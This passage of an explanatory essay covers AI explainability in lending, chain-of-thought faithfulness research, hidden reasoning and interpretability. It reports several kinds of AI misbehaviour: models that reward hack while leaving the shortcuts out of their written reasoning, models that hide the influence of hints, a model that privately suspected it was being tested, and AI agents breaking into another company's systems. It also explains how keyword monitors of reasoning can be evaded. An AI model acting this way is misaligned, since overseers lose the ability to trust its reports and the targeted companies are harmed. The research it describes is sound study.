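That is reasonable advice on choosing a model, but a weaker argument against a right to an explanation. The jurors assumed that more explanation meant less accuracy, but the researchers accept that this isn't always true. The gap in accuracy is sometimes small for records such as welfare files, as discussed in the section on Amsterdam. A hospital that uses an opaque model can also still show a patient the data it relied on and let her correct them, an option that none of the three systems included.

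Later surveys support the jurors only in part. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People cared more about interpretability when the stakes were high and resources scarce, but in those conditions they also put accuracy first if they had to choose. This matches the jurors' vote on kidneys but not their vote on criminal justice, where the stakes are also high. Their doubts about the data may have mattered more there than the stakes.

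When the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 British adults for a report published in 2023, only about one in ten put accuracy ahead of explanation. The question was about AI decisions in general, so respondents may not have been thinking of cases like a missed stroke, and their answers and the jurors' votes can both be sincere.

Other surveys measure whether people accept a use of AI at all. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that 56 percent of respondents found automated risk assessment for parole unacceptable and 57 percent objected to automated screening of job applications. These figures match a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, so they are too old to show what people think after several years of using chatbots. People who reject such a system outright, as Amsterdam's Participation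 Council did, may see no point in choosing between an accurate version and an explained one.

Stated preferences are most useful for deciding on a general policy before anyone knows whom it will disadvantage. The jurors could consider what they would want as a patient, a taxpayer or a victim of crime, and hear how others answered. This is a good way to test whether a public body's reasons for using an opaque system persuade people with no personal stake. But the 33 votes for system C don't override the claim of a patient whose record is wrong, and the votes aren't evidence of what the jurors themselves would want after a refusal. Researchers could test this by showing a future jury a few wrong decisions, with and without explanations, and letting it vote again.

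## Language models: written reasoning as an explanation, and who may read it

The most accurate system that the citizens' jurors could choose gave no explanation. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, are at least as opaque, but they will produce an explanation of anything on request. Reasoning models also write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the invented bank asked such a model about its applicant, the model might write something much like a credit officer's notes, stating that her income is modest, that she moved recently and that a missed payment adds to the risk, and then recommend a refusal.

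Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a language model's written reasoning comes before the answer and can help produce it, because the model uses everything it has written as input for the next word. When a model works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68, those numbers help it reach 408. But it computes each word with billions of parameters, and it doesn't have to write down every factor that affects the result. It may also have been likely to refuse a request before it wrote the first step.

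One way to check whether a model depends on its written steps is to alter them. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on them. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. The results varied widely between tasks, so a model that uses its written steps for arithmetic may not use them when deciding on a loan.

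### Planting a hint

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the answer. Researchers can't observe those causes directly in a large model, so they introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether it appears in the chain of thought.

They first ask a multiple-choice question, and the model answers C. Then they ask it again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model now answers A, the remark probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor. Suppose the hint changes 200 answers out of 1,000 and the model mentions it in 50 of those cases. Its faithfulness rate is 50 / 200 = 25 percent. (Some answers change by chance. If 20 of the 200 did, and none of those mentioned the hint, the rate would be 50 / 180, or 28 percent.)

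Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Both models are now well out of date. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so readers can't treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

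*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or 29 percent. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 percent for a ByteDance model to 89.9 percent for a recent DeepSeek model. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

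The models were least open about hints that pulled them towards consistency (35.5 percent) and hints that invited them to agree with someone else's view (53.9 percent). The second result is a problem for banks, because a credit officer who writes "this one looks risky to me" above the file gives the model that kind of hint.

These rates depend on the method used to judge whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Judges could disagree, for example, about a model that writes "the professor says A, but I'll work it out myself" and then chooses A for no good reason. Young applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A regulator that wanted to set a minimum rate would therefore also have to specify the method. The test covers only the planted influence, so a model that always mentions the professor could still leave out an influence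 that wasn't tested.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", at least one of its arguments must be wrong, even if each looks sensible alone. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

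Young's most useful result for governance is that a keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. The search probably overcounted, since few models could have reached 87.5 percent on the main measure, but the gap is still large. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, though the gap may also arise because answers are shorter and leave out a lot. Either way, someone who receives only the answer is much less likely to learn what influenced it.

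### Google's penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally made a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on that model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the full safety report.

The case concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended. A computer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A model asked to write a sorting program, for example, can get full marks by detecting the test and printing the expected list. Developers try to prevent such shortcuts by penalising them. In Google's case, the penalty also applied to the model's chain of thought, so the model could avoid it by writing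 about shortcuts less.

Google examined a small training run that was not part of any product. Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, the change for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be roughly this:

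| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only a tenth. The 61 percent refers to how often certain words appeared, so the model presumably also wrote more briefly or vaguely about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Someone who searched the reasoning for those words would have thought the problem was shrinking, although it was growing.

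In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker had reported the same pattern in 2025 after penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

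The same lesson applies to rules about explanations. If a regulator fined banks whenever a model's written reasoning mentioned an applicant's address, the easiest response would be to train or instruct the model not to mention addresses. The model might still count a short time at an address against applicants, and the regulator would have lost the evidence. The Senate committee behind the US rules on credit refusals hoped that having to give reasons would make lenders decide more fairly. That can work when lenders are penalized for bad decisions, but it works much less well when they are penalized only for explanations that look bad. A regulator could instead compare the model's decisions on pairs of files that differ only in the address, without penalizing what the written reasoning says.

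A company can't send a model's raw reasoning to customers, because it may be rambling, offensive or full of abandoned guesses. The company can keep the original unchanged and write a separate account for the customer, but then it has to decide who may read the original.

### Who may read the reasoning

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it withheld the chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor a chain of thought that it had not trained to comply with its policies or please users, and it didn't want to show users the uncensored result. It also cited competitive advantage, since a rival can train a cheaper model on a good model's written steps. Google and Anthropic at first showed users more of the original text, but both switched to summaries in 2025. DeepSeek published R1 with its reasoning visible,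 and anyone who runs a downloadable model can keep all the text it produces.

Software developers objected. Simon Willison, who builds tools on language models, called OpenAI's decision a big step backwards because developers could no longer see how a model had dealt with a complicated prompt. Customers also paid by the word for the hidden text. The problem is more serious for a bank that sees only the summary, because it can't check whether the summary left out the professor or the officer's remark about risk. If the original reasoning mentioned the deciding factor in 60 percent of cases, and the summary kept it in 80 percent of those, the bank would read about it in only 48 percent of cases.

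OpenAI's first reason is a good reason not to edit the original text, and Google's experience supports it. It is a weaker reason to withhold the text from an auditor, who puts no pressure on the model unless the company starts training it to produce text that auditors approve of. The competitive reason resembles the trade secrecy plea in the Austrian credit score case, and confidential review by a court or regulator could work here too. The reasoning text for a single applicant would be of little use to a rival, unlike the texts for millions of applicants.

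Outside evaluators get the access a company agrees to give them. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI for six days. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their evidence consisted mainly of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with a message board. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

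This gives evaluators unusually deep access to text, but the most useful test is to change one fact and see whether the result changes, which requires running the model. With transcripts alone, evaluators can find what is in the written reasoning but have little chance of discovering what is missing from it.

The public mostly relies on system cards, reports that companies publish about their models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, outside testing and the risk of losing control of the model. Its assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend, begins on page 90, and the figures on the accidental penalty follow. Google deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result, though few readers would have found it without people like Cheng. Google's earlier reporting was thinner. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released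 safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company published its 2025 report on that model weeks after releasing it, and that a governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome".

| Reader | What they can usually get | What they can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the model | Full reasoning, the model and its internal activity | Whether a change to the input or the model changes the result |
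| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to, sometimes transcripts without the model | What the model wrote in recorded cases |
| Deployer, such as the bank | The answer and often a summary, or everything if it runs a downloadable model | Whether a changed file gets a different answer |
| Affected person | What the deployer passes on | Whether the facts about her are right |
| Public | System cards | The company's test results, but no individual decision |

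The deployer's row matters most to someone who has been refused a loan. The bank, as the deployer, may not be able to read the model's full reasoning, but it can run the model on the applicant's file as often as it likes.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's text can leave things out, so another approach is to examine the calculation itself. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, which change with every word. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together. Success would have made language models more readable, like Amsterdam's sum of curves.

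In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) explained a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Neither team has given up on interpretability, but a law that made developers explain the full workings of a large language model would currently require something the leading researchers can't do.

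Anthropic made the change partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less to people monitoring the model than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. So a disclosure rule built around the chain of thought could lose its value as models improve, even if every company obeyed it.

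Translating activations into ordinary language has proved easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for training two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of activations, h, into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the list, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for minimizing the difference between h and ĥ, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

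When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, this method indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers supported such findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader.

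The method can also reveal characteristics of a user that the model has inferred from context, such as gender or occupation. This could matter in lending, where a model may infer an applicant's gender from her employment history even if the bank has deleted it from her file. But finding gender in the activations doesn't show that it affected the recommendation, just as a loan officer can notice that an applicant is a woman and still treat her fairly. To find out, the bank would have to change the clues to her gender, or the activations themselves, and see whether the recommendation changed.

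A simpler tool is a probe, a small program that looks for one pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it using little enough computation to run while a model is working. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe can find a shortcut that is missing from the written reasoning, but only if someone has already decided what to look for.

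Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on methods that translate activations into text, though its team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This use is sensible because a company can tolerate some false alarms if each one only leads to a closer look. An applicant has much more to lose if a bank tells her that an activation reader found "concern about income" and treats this as the reason for refusing her.

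Reading activations also requires access to the model itself. A bank that rents a model over the internet can't do it, and neither can its regulator unless the provider cooperates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code, with trained versions for popular open models, so a bank that runs one of those models could try the method on its own system. Lindsey mentions a growing need for "legible public communication" about what causes models to misbehave. For now, the public has to rely on the company's account of what it found.

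### What the bank could truthfully tell the applicant

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a rented reasoning model. The model reads the applicant's form, bank statements and credit report, and recommends a refusal, stating that her income is too low. An officer accepts the recommendation after a quick look. If the model's text is the bank's only evidence, the bank doesn't know whether it refused her because of her income, even though a letter saying so would be the easiest to write. Assuring her that her address played no part, on the basis that the model never mentioned it, would be just as risky.

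The bank knows that it used a language model, which documents and instructions the model received, and what the officer did with the recommendation. It can send the applicant the facts the model took from her documents, including the missed payment. It can also quote the model's stated reasons, if it makes clear that they are the model's own account and that nobody has confirmed them.

To find out more, the bank can run the file again with one fact changed. A single run proves little, since a language model can give different recommendations on the same file. Suppose the model recommends approval in 2 of 20 runs on the original file, in 3 of 20 with a higher income, and in 17 of 20 without the missed payment. The bank could then write:

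> "We used a language model to assess your application, and a member of staff accepted its recommendation. The model gave your income as its reason. The result hardly changed when we tested your application with a higher income, but the model usually recommended approval when we removed the missed payment of 4 March. Please tell us if that payment is recorded wrongly."

This letter would be more useful to her than the model's reasoning, because it leads her to the entry she can check. It also comes closer to meeting the CJEU's requirement to describe the procedure the bank "actually applied", although no court has yet ruled on whether repeated runs are enough. The tests only work if the bank removes the missed payment everywhere it appears, including in her bank statements. If the provider updates the model in the meantime, the bank will be testing a different system from the one that produced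 her refusal, so it needs a contract that keeps the old version available.

If neither the model's text nor the tests identify a reason for the refusal, the bank should tell the applicant so and have an officer decide again from the documents. The officer could then give reasons, provided that they were the officer's own and not just a rewording of the model's. If the bank let the model's refusal stand, a letter admitting that it couldn't identify a reason would probably not satisfy the US rule on specific reasons or give the applicant the "main elements" of the decision under Article 86.

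The bank could also design the process to need less guesswork. Qing Lyu and colleagues developed a method in which a language model translates a question into computer code, and an ordinary program then runs the code to get the answer. The code faithfully explains the second stage because running it produced the answer. Similarly, the bank could have the language model extract three facts from the documents. The bank would then ask the applicant to confirm them and calculate the score with its old formula. If the model had misread a missed payment, she could correct the error before anyone refused her. The method would suit a loan with a few agreed criteria better than an assessment of whether a business plan is convincing, for which the bank has no formula.
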